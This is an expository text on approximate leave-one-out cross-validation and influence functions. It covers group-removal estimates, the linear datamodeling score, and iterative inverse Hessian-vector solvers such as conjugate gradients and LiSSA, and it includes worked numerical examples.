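$$\hat\theta_{-i}\approx\hat\theta+d+\frac1nH^{-1}H_i\,d-\frac12H^{-1}T[d,d],$$

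where $T[d,d]$ is the vector that results from applying the third derivatives of the average loss to $d$ twice. The term with $H_i$ begins to correct for the deleted example's curvature. The term with $T$ accounts for the change in curvature as the parameters move, which the Newton step leaves out. In the log-odds example, the second-order estimates are 0.625, 0.05125 and 0.0050125. At $n=1{,}000$ the error is about 0.00000004, some 200 times smaller than the Newton step's.

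*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) shows how to compute the terms of every order recursively. Each new derivative appears in its equation only once, multiplied by $H$, so one inverse is enough for all orders. Automatic differentiation computes the remaining terms without storing the large arrays of third and higher derivatives. An expansion to order $k$ has an error of order $\delta^{k+1}$, or $1/n^{k+1}$ for a leave-one-out refit with bounded gradients, but the constants in these bounds can grow quickly with the number of parameters. At high leverage, adding orders reduces the error slowly, as the earlier regression showed, whereas the Newton step removes the whole error in least squares.

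### When the number of parameters grows with the data

The $1/n^2$ rate requires the constants to stay fixed as $n$ grows. If the number of parameters also grows, the constants generally increase, because a gradient with more entries usually has a larger norm.

In least squares, deleting a point with leverage $h_i$ changes its residual from $r_i$ to $r_i/(1-h_i)$, but the infinitesimal jackknife predicts $r_i(1+h_i)$. Its estimate of the squared error is therefore $(1-h_i^2)^2$ times the exact one. The average leverage is $p/n$, and if every point has that leverage, the infinitesimal jackknife's estimate of the cross-validation error is 2% too low when $p/n$ is 0.1, 44% too low when it is 0.5 and 87% too low when it is 0.8. These percentages don't shrink as $n$ grows if $p/n$ stays the same. The Newton step is exact for least squares at all of these ratios.

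For logistic regression the Newton step is only approximate, but it is still more accurate than the infinitesimal jackknife. Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression with independent Gaussian inputs and $p$ well below $\sqrt n$. When one point is removed, the Newton step's error is of order $p/n^2$, and the gap between the two estimates is of order $p^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The size of the gap follows from the leverage. A typical gradient has length $\sqrt p$, so deleting a point moves the parameters by about $\sqrt p/n$, and the infinitesimal jackknife misses a share $p/n$ of that movement. Rubinstein and Hopkins derive lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so the difference isn't just a result of loose analysis. With 100 parameters, the infinitesimal jackknife's error would be roughly ten times the Newton step's.

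The guarantees for the Newton step are weaker when $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. According to Stephenson, Udell and Broderick's summary of results by Rad and Maleki, the step's error shrinks faster than $1/n$ when $p is fixed, but as $1/\sqrt n$, under suitable conditions, when $p$ grows with $n$. The slower rate is still useful because, in this regime, deleting a point changes its own prediction by an amount that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

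*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) bounds the error in predictions for a new input, also with $n/p$ fixed. The largest error over all $n$ approximate refits is of order $1/\sqrt p$, apart from a factor that can depend on $n$. The paper uses these refits to build prediction intervals and proves that, in the limit, the intervals contain the true outcome with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, for a level $\alpha$ the analyst chooses.

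Experiments confirm that accuracy falls when the number of parameters grows with the number of examples. Stephenson and Broderick fitted penalised logistic regressions to between 500 and 5,000 examples. They found both approximations much less accurate with one parameter for every ten examples than with two parameters at every sample size, even though only two of the true coefficients were nonzero in either case. They point out that this is a problem for approximate cross-validation, since there is little need to cross-validate a model with few parameters and a lot of data.

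The number of parameters can overstate the difficulty, though. Many datasets have inputs that are close to low rank, meaning they vary mainly along a few directions. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, when the model penalizes the sum of squared parameters, inputs of exact rank $R$ give the same approximation error as a problem with only $R$ parameters. In a simulated Poisson regression, the infinitesimal jackknife was as accurate on rank-40 data with hundreds or thousands of input variables as on data with 40.

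They also use the low rank to save computation, by keeping only the largest eigenvalues of the data's part of the Hessian. The inverse is largest along the directions this drops, but those directions matter little because the calculation only needs $x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, and the inputs lie mostly along directions with large eigenvalues. On a dataset of blog posts with about 20,000 examples and 20,000 features, they estimated that exact leave-one-out cross-validation would take nearly ten months. The ordinary Newton step took nearly five minutes and the low-rank version took 40 seconds.

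The method includes an error bound for each example that is quick to compute. The bounds are loose, and for one or two examples they can be too large to be useful. Stephenson and colleagues suggest refitting the model exactly for those examples.

### Penalties with corners

The lasso penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which sets many parameters to exactly zero. This makes the lasso popular when there are more inputs than examples. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so the penalty has no second derivative there and neither formula applies directly.

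One solution is to smooth the corner, as Koh and Liang did for the hinge loss. Another is to drop the parameters that the full fit set to zero and apply the formulas to the rest, called the support. This works if deleting an example doesn't change the support. Stephenson and Broderick proved that, for linear and logistic regression, every leave-one-out refit has the same support with high probability. Their conditions include a strong enough penalty, true nonzero coefficients that are not too small, and limited correlation between the relevant and irrelevant inputs. The error then depends on the size of the support, and $p$ can grow almost exponentially with $n$.

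In simulations with 500 examples and 40,000 inputs, five of which mattered, the infinitesimal jackknife restricted to the support came within 0.06% of exact cross-validation. Smoothing the corner of the L1 penalty was less accurate by orders of magnitude and slower than exact cross-validation with an efficient lasso solver. On 20,242 news articles with 30,000 inputs, both approximations restricted to the support took three minutes in total, while exact cross-validation would have taken an estimated two weeks or more.

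However, deleting an example can change the support, especially when the penalty is weak. Wilson and colleagues constructed a one-parameter lasso in which the infinitesimal jackknife's error in the cross-validated loss is about $1/(4n)$, far more than $1/n^2$. In a lasso-penalised logistic regression with 150 examples and about as many parameters, the Newton step on the support had an error above 100% at weak penalties, and the infinitesimal jackknife had an even larger error.

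Wilson and colleagues' remedy, the proximal Newton step, replaces the loss with a quadratic but keeps the penalty exact, so a parameter can move to zero or away from it. The $1/n^2$ bound then holds even if the penalty is not smooth, as long as the objective has enough curvature. Each deletion requires solving a small lasso problem instead of applying a formula. On three biological datasets, the method was 14 to 27 times as fast as exact cross-validation, with relative errors below 2%. When the researchers halved the penalty on one dataset, which reduced the curvature, the error rose to about 14%.

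Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain, in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions*, why working on the support often succeeds even when the support changes. They study lasso-type penalties combined with a squared penalty, with $p$ in proportion to $n$, and show that deleting one example changes the status of at most about $\sqrt n$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Restricting each refit to the original support then changes the cross-validated loss by about $1/\sqrt n$ on average, again up to logarithmic factors. Cross-validation itself has an error of about that size, so the restriction loses little accuracy.

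An earlier bound for this setting shrank only as $n^{-1/24}$, so halving it would take almost 17 million times as much data. The new bound covers only the restriction to the support. The Newton step on the support adds its own error, for which Lin and colleagues rely on Rad and Maleki's analysis.

### Models stopped before the optimum

All of these bounds assume that the fit is an exact minimum. In the gene-clustering test, the infinitesimal jackknife did not work well when some optimisers stopped at points with fairly large gradients, and Giordano and colleagues had to use a more precise optimiser to get good agreement. If training is stopped early on purpose to prevent overfitting, the right comparison is a leave-one-out model trained for the same number of steps.

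Luo and colleagues applied the two formulas to an unfinished fit, using the full gradient of the remaining data in place of $-g_i/n$. Early in training, both were less accurate than making no correction. Most of that gradient is there because training is unfinished, so the formulas move the estimate towards the final minimum instead of estimating a model at the same stage of training.

Their own method, iterative approximate cross-validation, follows all $n$ leave-one-out models during training. Let $F_{-i}$ be the total loss without example $i$, let $\hat\theta^{(t)}$ be the parameters after $t$ steps of gradient descent on all the data, and let $\tilde\theta_{-i}^{(t)}$ be the estimate of the model trained without example $i$. With step size $\alpha$, the update is

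$$\tilde\theta_{-i}^{(t)}=\tilde\theta_{-i}^{(t-1)}-\alpha\Big(\nabla F_{-i}(\hat\theta^{(t-1)})+\nabla^2F_{-i}(\hat\theta^{(t-1)})\big[\tilde\theta_{-i}^{(t-1)}-\hat\theta^{(t-1)}\big]\Big).$$

The method estimates each model's gradient from the gradient and Hessian at $\hat\theta^{(t-1)}$, a point that all $n$ models share. A step then takes on the order of $np^2$ operations instead of $n^2p$, which saves time when there are many more examples than parameters.

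For gradient descent, Luo and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order $1/n^2$ at every step if the loss has enough curvature along the whole training path. If training converges, the estimate converges to the Newton step. For stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of about $K$ examples at each step, the bound weakens to order $1/(nK)$.

In simulated logistic regressions with 20 parameters, increasing $n$ from 250 to 1,000 reduced the iterative method's final error from 0.0015 to 0.000068, more than the sixteenfold drop that a $1/n^2$ rate implies. At $n=1{,}000$, the method was six to seven times as fast as exact leave-one-out training. After 100,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary Newton step was still less accurate than the iterative method.

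## Removing many points at once and testing scores by retraining

Analysts often want to know how a model would change without a whole group of examples, such as the data from one source or the labels from one annotator. They can estimate this by adding up the influence scores of the group's members. Researchers use the same sums to test influence scores in neural networks, where the effect of a single example is usually too small to measure.

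### Why the scores add up

To remove a group $S$ of $k$ examples, we lower all their weights together. The derivation is the same as for one example, except that the group's gradients appear as a sum:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}\approx\hat\theta+d_S,\qquad d_S=\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i.$$

Multiplying the predicted parameter change by the gradient of the query's loss gives the predicted change in that loss, which is $1/n$ times the sum of the group members' influence scores. Once we have all $n$ scores, predicting the effect of removing any group of $k$ examples takes only $k$ additions. To find the group of $k$ examples with the largest predicted effect, we take the $k$ examples with the highest scores.

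The exact effects of removing examples generally don't add up in this way. Let $H_S=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}H_i$ be the group's share of the Hessian. The Newton step for the group inverts $H-H_S$, while the sum of scores uses the inverse of the full $H$. The sum also leaves out the change in how much the fit depends on the other examples when one is removed.

The error can be large when the removed points are identical. Suppose the earlier regression through the origin has a second copy of the point $x=3$, $y=6$. The fitted slope is now $39/21$, or about 1.857. Removing one copy lowers the slope by only 0.107, because the other copy still pulls the line up. Removing both lowers it by 0.857, eight times as much. The infinitesimal jackknife predicts a fall of 0.061 for each copy and 0.122 for the pair, a seventh of the true change. Adding the exact effects of removing each copy separately gives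 0.214, a quarter of the true change.

For $k$ identical points in least squares, each with leverage $h$, the true change from removing them is the predicted sum divided by $1-kh$. Here $kh$ is 6/7. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) prove the same relation between the sum and the Newton step for logistic regression and similar classifiers. When we add a group to the data instead, the sum tends to overestimate the change, because a second copy changes the fit less than the first did.

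### Accurate rankings, inaccurate sizes

Koh and colleagues tested the sums on penalised logistic regressions for five datasets, including handwritten digits, spam and hospital readmissions. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the test hard, they chose most groups so that their examples had similar features or gradients, belonged to one class, or had large influence on the same query.

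The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predicted sizes were often far off. The predictions usually underestimated the actual effect, except for groups whose removal should lower the query's loss. Part of the agreement may come from the hundredfold range in group size, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. But the correlations were also high for naturally occurring groups, at 0.77 to 0.86 when the researchers grouped 392,702 sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them.

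The Newton step was close to the actual effect in most of these tests, so most of the error came from keeping the removed examples' curvature in the Hessian. For identical points, this error shrinks the estimate by the factor $1-kh$, which can change the order of the groups only if the factor differs between them. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which the sum and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. They could not fully explain why the sum worked so much better on real datasets than their theory guaranteed.

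*Rescaled Influence Functions* offers an explanation, which is that the sums are roughly proportional to the true effects if most examples have similar leverages. It also reports that the sums ranked groups of different kinds in the wrong order for a cat-and-dog classifier trained on real data, because the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the researchers had chosen the groups.

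### Corrections for groups

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the second-order term in the weights. They ignore third derivatives and raise the remaining examples' weights so that the total stays constant. If $a=k/n$ is the fraction removed, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{-S}\approx\hat\theta+\frac{(1-2a)\,d_S+H^{-1}H_S\,d_S}{(1-a)^2}.$$

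For the two identical points, it predicts a fall of 0.360, about three times the plain sum but less than half the true change. The product $H_Sd_S$ contains a term for every pair of removed examples, so sorting examples by score no longer finds the most influential group. Once $d_S$ and $H^{-1}g_q$ are known, the correction requires one more Hessian-vector product, which can be computed without forming the Hessian.

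In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% in nearly all tests that removed over 36% of the data at random. When the removed points all came from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every group size. In a small neural network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with retraining.

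Rescaled influence functions keep the sum but replace each term with that example's own Newton step, which adds almost no computation in logistic regression. *Rescaled Influence Functions* tested the method on images, text and audio, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled sums were close to the actual effects in nearly every case, while the plain sums were usually too small. The two sums agreed when the penalty was strong or the examples far outnumbered the parameters.

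Rescaling corrects for each example's own curvature but not for interactions between examples, so it still predicts only a quarter of the change for the two identical points. The method's error bound assumes that different examples have gradients and curvatures in nearly perpendicular directions, but duplicates have the same ones. For least squares with random Gaussian inputs, the analysis suggests that the rescaled sum stays close to the group's Newton step if $k$ is well below $n/\sqrt p$. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, that means removing far fewer than 1,000 examples.

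Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, leave the parameter estimate as it is and add the curvature of the query's loss. If $H_q$ is the Hessian of that loss, their estimate is

$$L(z_q,\hat\theta_{-S})-L(z_q,\hat\theta)\approx g_q^\top d_S+\frac12\,d_S^\top H_q\,d_S.$$

The last term is also a sum over pairs. In classification, it is typically positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels.

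They tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, an image network. Each group usually contained 400 examples with similar model outputs, and the target was the average loss on held-out data. The plain sum's rank correlation with retraining was high on handwritten digits but near zero in the harder cases. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable in the same tests, and combining it with the interaction term either made little difference or substantially reduced the correlation.

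The interaction term requires products with $H_q$ but no further inverse. Heo and colleagues also used the term to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selection with and without the term took 31 GPU-hours in total, including a preliminary fine-tuning run. The average score on seven tasks was 66.9 with the term, 57.3 without it and 63.0 for random selection.

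But the interaction term can't correct an error in the parameter estimate. Suppose the query in the regression with two identical points is $x=1$, $y=1$. Removing both copies lowers the query's loss by 0.367. The plain sum predicts a fall of 0.105, and adding the interaction term changes this to 0.097, which is slightly worse.

### The linear datamodeling score

Koh and Liang tested influence scores by removing one example and retraining. This is difficult with a neural network, because two training runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of one example. Removing a random half of the data has a much larger effect. If 10,000 examples have independent effects of similar size, outcomes vary across random halves by about 50 times the effect of removing one example. Averaging repeated runs reduces noise only with the square root of their number, so single removals would need 2,500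 times as many runs to reach the same ratio of signal to noise.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this idea into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a standard test of attribution methods. The procedure is to draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of a fixed size, train a model on each, and record an output $f$ for the query. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values:

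$$\mathrm{LDS}(z_q)=\rho\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\mathcal I(z_i,z_q)\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed, and researchers average it over many queries. With the sign convention used here, $f$ has to rise when the query's loss falls, so we can set $f$ to minus the loss.

We can calculate an LDS for the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with 3 as the query. The influence scores are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6. The table compares four subsets of three numbers each, ranked from lowest loss to highest.

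| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | −0.7 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 10 | −3 | 1.1 | 2.00 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 10 | −5 | 1.5 | 3.56 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 for two subsets and match for the other two. The squared differences sum to 2, so the Spearman correlation is $1-\frac{6\cdot 2}{4(4^2-1)}=0.8$.

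This is a high LDS, yet two of the predicted losses are negative, which is impossible for a squared error, and the others are far too low. Multiplying every influence score by ten would leave the LDS unchanged. A high LDS is therefore evidence that influence scores can rank changes to the data, but not that they can predict how much the loss will change.

The LDS also depends on summing individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that these scores do not retain all joint effects. For example, if the data consist of two pairs of duplicates, and the model succeeds only when it trains on at least one example from each pair, then four of the six possible two-example subsets succeed and two fail. If all four examples have equal scores, every subset has the same sum, so the sums don't distinguish the subsets that fail from those that succeed. Large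 random subsets rarely leave out a whole cluster of similar examples, so a good LDS is weak evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing such a cluster.

### The cost of the test

Estimating the LDS usually takes hundreds of training runs. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 models. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 in its benchmarks, each trained on half the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and trains several models on each, with different random seeds. Five seeds per subset would mean 500 runs. The same models can be reused for every query and attribution method, which makes the training easier to justify.

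The repeated runs are necessary because training noise lowers the correlation even when the scores are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the variance between runs on the same subset relative to the variance between subsets. If this ratio is $v$ and we average $R$ runs per subset, the Pearson correlation is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+v/R}$. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the median ratio was 3.43, so a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39, so five runs raised the highest possible correlation above 0.95.

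An LDS therefore means little unless we know how many runs were used to compute it. For comparison, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer trainings. A separate correction for the bias from using few subsets made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96 on CIFAR-10.

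### Removing the top-ranked examples

Counterfactual retraining tests the top of the ranking directly. Researchers remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain the model and measure how much its output changes. They compare this change with the change from removing the same number of random examples or another method's top-ranked examples. In the table above, removing 1 and 2, the two numbers with the highest scores, leaves the last subset. The loss rises by 3.06, the most for any pair, although the predicted rise is 1.0.

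*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the test to image generators. The researchers removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, retrained the model, and measured how much 60 generated images differed from those the original model produced with the same random seeds. Each attribution method selects different examples, so each needs its own retrained models, whereas the LDS can use the same retrained models for every method. The test also can't show whether a method has missed a more influential group, unless someone finds that group in another way.

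Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, used both tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compare ways of compressing gradients. Their method did better than the others on both. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, retraining would have taken too much computation, so they measured how well each method's rankings agreed with those from a less compressed influence calculation. On GPT-2, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 with the LDS across configurations, depending on how they measured it. But for the larger models, this measure can't reveal errors in the reference rankings, because a method that reproduced them would score well.

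## Solving for the inverse Hessian iteratively

Every estimate so far, for one example or for a group, needs the inverse Hessian. The direct method computes the full Hessian from the $n$ training examples, which takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and then inverts it, which takes on the order of $p^3$. For Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits, with $n=55{,}000$ and $p=7{,}840$, forming the matrix takes about $3.4\times10^{12}$ operations and inverting it takes about $4.8\times10^{11}$. An ordinary computer can easily do both.

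A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Rahimi (2026) points out in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* that even the largest data centres couldn't store it. Inverting it would take about $10^{27}$ operations, or about 32 years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second.

An influence score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, not the whole inverse. We can approximate this inverse Hessian-vector product by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$.

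### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

If the parameters move a small distance $r$ along a vector $v$, the gradient of the average loss, $\nabla F$, changes by about $rHv$. The product $Hv$ is therefore the derivative of the gradient along $v$:

$$Hv=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\nabla F(\hat\theta+rv)-\nabla F(\hat\theta)}{r}.$$

We could choose a small $r$ and subtract one gradient from the other, but this loses precision. If the two gradients agree in their first six digits and the computer keeps seven, the difference has only one reliable digit. A larger $r$ avoids the rounding problem but makes the approximation worse.

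In *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, Pearlmutter (1994) showed how to compute the derivative exactly by differentiating each line of the gradient calculation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. For an input of 1 and a target of 5, the error is $e=ab-5$ and the loss is $\tfrac12e^2$. At $a=2$ and $b=3$, the error is 1 and the gradient $(be,\,ae)$ is $(3,2)$.

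To multiply the Hessian by $v=(v_a,v_b)$, we let $a$ and $b$ change at the rates $v_a$ and $v_b$. The error then changes at the rate $\dot e=bv_a+av_b$, and the two entries of the gradient change at the rates

$$v_b\,e+b\,\dot e\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_a\,e+a\,\dot e.$$

For $v=(1,0)$, these formulas give $\dot e=3$ and the vector $(9,7)$, which is the first column of the Hessian $\begin{pmatrix}9&7\\7&4\end{pmatrix}$. We get this column without computing the other one.

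Computing a Hessian-vector product adds one line of similar length to each line of the gradient calculation, no matter how many weights the network has. The product therefore takes about as much computation as a gradient, roughly in proportion to $p$ for one example and to $np$ for the whole training set. It needs memory only in proportion to $p$. Automatic differentiation software can get the same result by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $v$, and differentiating the resulting number. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses this version for models that must obey a conservation law.

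### One solve for each query

The influence score is $g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Read from right to left, it calls for an inverse Hessian-vector product for every training example. Koh and Liang start from the other end. Because the Hessian is symmetric, they can compute

$$u=H^{-1}g_q$$

once for the query and then take the dot product $u^\top g_i$ with each training gradient. For one query and 55,000 training images, this replaces 55,000 solves with one. The dot products still require the gradient of every training example, which means a pass through the whole training set.

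If we instead want the effect of one training example on many queries, it takes less computation to solve for $H^{-1}g_i$ once and reuse the result. Neither order reduces the number of solves for self-influence, where each example is its own query. Ranking the 4,147 training emails in Koh and Liang's spam test by self-influence would take 4,147 solves.

### Conjugate gradients

Finding $u$ is the same as minimising the quadratic

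$$Q(u)=\tfrac12u^\top Hu-g_q^\top u,$$

because its gradient, $Hu-g_q$, is zero exactly when $u=H^{-1}g_q$. Plain gradient descent on this quadratic is slow if the curvature differs a lot between directions. The steps have to be short enough for the steepest direction, so progress along the flat ones takes a long time.

Conjugate gradients, a method from the 1950s, chooses its directions so that a step along one doesn't spoil the progress made along the earlier ones. It starts with $u_0=0$ and sets both the remaining error $b_0$ and the search direction $w_0$ to $g_q$. Each step is then

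$$\gamma_k=\frac{b_k^\top b_k}{w_k^\top Hw_k},\qquad u_{k+1}=u_k+\gamma_kw_k,\qquad b_{k+1}=b_k-\gamma_kHw_k,\qquad w_{k+1}=b_{k+1}+\frac{b_{k+1}^\top b_{k+1}}{b_k^\top b_k}\,w_k.$$

The step size $\gamma_k$ minimises $Q$ along the current direction. The vector $b_k$ equals $g_q-Hu_k$, so it measures how far $u_k$ is from solving $Hu=g_q$. The algorithm uses the Hessian only in the product $Hw_k$, which it computes once per step and uses twice.

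The earlier two-parameter example has curvatures 10 and 0.1, a query gradient of $(1,-0.05)$ and a training gradient of $(1,1)$. The exact solution is $u=(0.1,-0.5)$, which gives a score of −0.4. After one step of conjugate gradients, $u$ is about $(0.100,-0.005)$. The component in the steep direction is nearly right, but the component in the flat direction is only about 1% of its exact value, so the score is 0.095, which has the wrong sign. The second step gives the exact solution.

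*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that, in exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as there are parameters. Running all $p$ steps would take on the order of $np^2$ operations, as many as forming the Hessian, so the savings come from stopping early. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with $\sqrt\kappa$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The growth is slower if the curvatures cluster around a few values.

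The score can be wrong even when the residual $b_k$ is small. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) applies conjugate gradients to deep networks and stops when $\|b_k\|^2$ falls below 1% of its starting value, or after 20 steps. In the two-parameter example, $\|b_k\|^2$ falls to 0.25% after the first step, so the same rule would accept a score with the wrong sign. An error in a flat direction hardly shows up in $b_k$, because multiplying by $H$ shrinks it. The rule is safer in that paper's setting because the matrix being inverted is the identity plus a multiple of a Hessian, which makes nearly flat directions less of a problem.

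The method also assumes that the Hessian is positive definite, since otherwise $Q$ has no minimum. Pearlmutter suggests minimising $\|Hu-g_q\|^2$ in that case, but this squares the condition number, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

Deep networks are badly conditioned, and Rahimi proposes an exact method that doesn't iterate. It rewrites the equation as a larger one in which each layer interacts only with its neighbours, then solves it layer by layer. The number of operations grows linearly with the number of layers and with the cube of the layer size. For 100 layers of 10,000 parameters each, with no more activations than parameters in a layer, the method takes about $10^{14}$ operations, compared with $10^{18}$ for direct inversion. But most large networks are wide rather than deep, and a single layer with 100 million parameters would take $10^{24}$ operations. Rahimi also derives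 the method for the loss on a single input, whereas influence scores need the inverse of the Hessian averaged over the training set, which can't be found by averaging the inverses for individual inputs.

Conjugate gradients therefore remains the usual way to compute an accurate inverse Hessian-vector product, according to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026). Every step goes through all $n$ training examples, which is a drawback for large datasets. Computing $Hw_k$ on a random batch would be faster, but conjugate gradients works poorly with noisy products because each direction depends on the accuracy of the earlier ones.

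### The stochastic Neumann series

For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, the geometric series gives

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^3+\cdots$$

The Neumann series is the same formula for matrices. If all the eigenvalues of $H$ (its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions) are between 0 and 2, then

$$H^{-1}g_q=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-H)^jg_q.$$

We can build up the sum with a recursion that uses one Hessian-vector product per step:

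$$u_0=g_q,\qquad u_j=g_q+(I-H)\,u_{j-1}.$$

Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, replaced $H$ in each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. They used this algorithm, LiSSA (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm), to train models with approximate Newton steps. Because the samples are independent, the expected value of a product of sampled matrices is the product of their expected values, so on average the recursion gives the same answer as it would with the full Hessian.

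The original method was for models such as logistic regression, where an example's Hessian is a multiple of $x_ix_i^\top$, so multiplying it by a vector takes only about $p$ operations. Koh and Liang combined the recursion with Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector product, which keeps each step at about $p$ operations in other models. They run $J$ steps, repeat the procedure $R$ times with new samples, and average the results to reduce noise.

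The series diverges if the Hessian's eigenvalues are too large. Koh and Liang assume that no example's Hessian has an eigenvalue above 1, and scale down the loss if necessary, which doesn't move its minimum. For linear models with bounded inputs, they can calculate a safe scale. For other models, they tune the scale until the series converges.

We can write the scale as a step size $\alpha$ and include damping. If $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the example or batch drawn at step $j$, the recursion becomes

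$$u_0=0,\qquad u_j=u_{j-1}-\alpha\Big[(\tilde H_j+\lambda I)\,u_{j-1}-g_q\Big].$$

The bracket estimates the gradient of the quadratic $Q$, with damping added to the Hessian. LiSSA is therefore stochastic gradient descent on the same problem that conjugate gradients solves, as Agarwal and colleagues noted. The noise comes only from the Hessian, because the query gradient is exact.

Some versions of the recursion add $g_q$ instead of $\alpha g_q$ at each step. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives one such version, which converges to $1/\alpha$ times the inverse Hessian-vector product. The factor of $1/\alpha$ doesn't change the ranking of the training examples, but we have to remove it before comparing the scores with actual retraining.

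With $R$ repeats of $J$ steps and $b$ examples per step, the solve takes on the order of $RJbp$ operations, and the dot products with all $n$ training gradients add another $np$. Koh and Liang found that about $n$ sampled Hessian-vector products in total gave accurate results, so one query takes on the order of $np$ operations. In their digit test they used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps with one image per step. That is 50,000 products, fewer than the 55,000 needed for a single conjugate gradient step over all 55,000 images.

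| Method | Operations to solve for one query | For the digits | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | $np^2+p^3$ once, then $p^2$ per query | $3.9\times10^{12}$ once, then $6\times10^7$ | $p^2$ |
| Conjugate gradients, 100 steps | $100\,np$ | $4.3\times10^{10}$ | $p$ |
| LiSSA, 10 repeats of 5,000 steps | $50{,}000\,p$ | $3.9\times10^8$ | $p$ |

The table leaves out constant factors and the dot products. For a model this small, direct inversion takes less total computation than conjugate gradients after about 90 queries, because the inverse can be reused. It would take less than LiSSA only after more than 10,000 queries.

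### Choosing the step size, batch size and number of steps

Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step with the full Hessian multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha\sigma$. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so $\alpha$ must be positive and less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* divides the Hessian by its largest eigenvalue, which allows a step size of 1.

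The largest curvature limits the step size, and the smallest then determines how long the solve takes. With $\alpha=0.1$ in the two-parameter example, the steep direction converges in one step. The error in the flat direction shrinks by only 1% per step, so the score doesn't turn negative until step 23. The flat direction takes 459 steps to come within 1% of its exact value, compared with two steps of conjugate gradients.

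In theory, Agarwal and colleagues' method needs at least $2\kappa\ln(4\kappa)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of any single example divided by the smallest curvature of the average loss. If $\kappa$ is 100, it needs about 1,200 steps. The number of repeats needed grows with the square of a similar ratio in the worst case, but one was often enough in their experiments, and they suspected that the theoretical requirement was too pessimistic.

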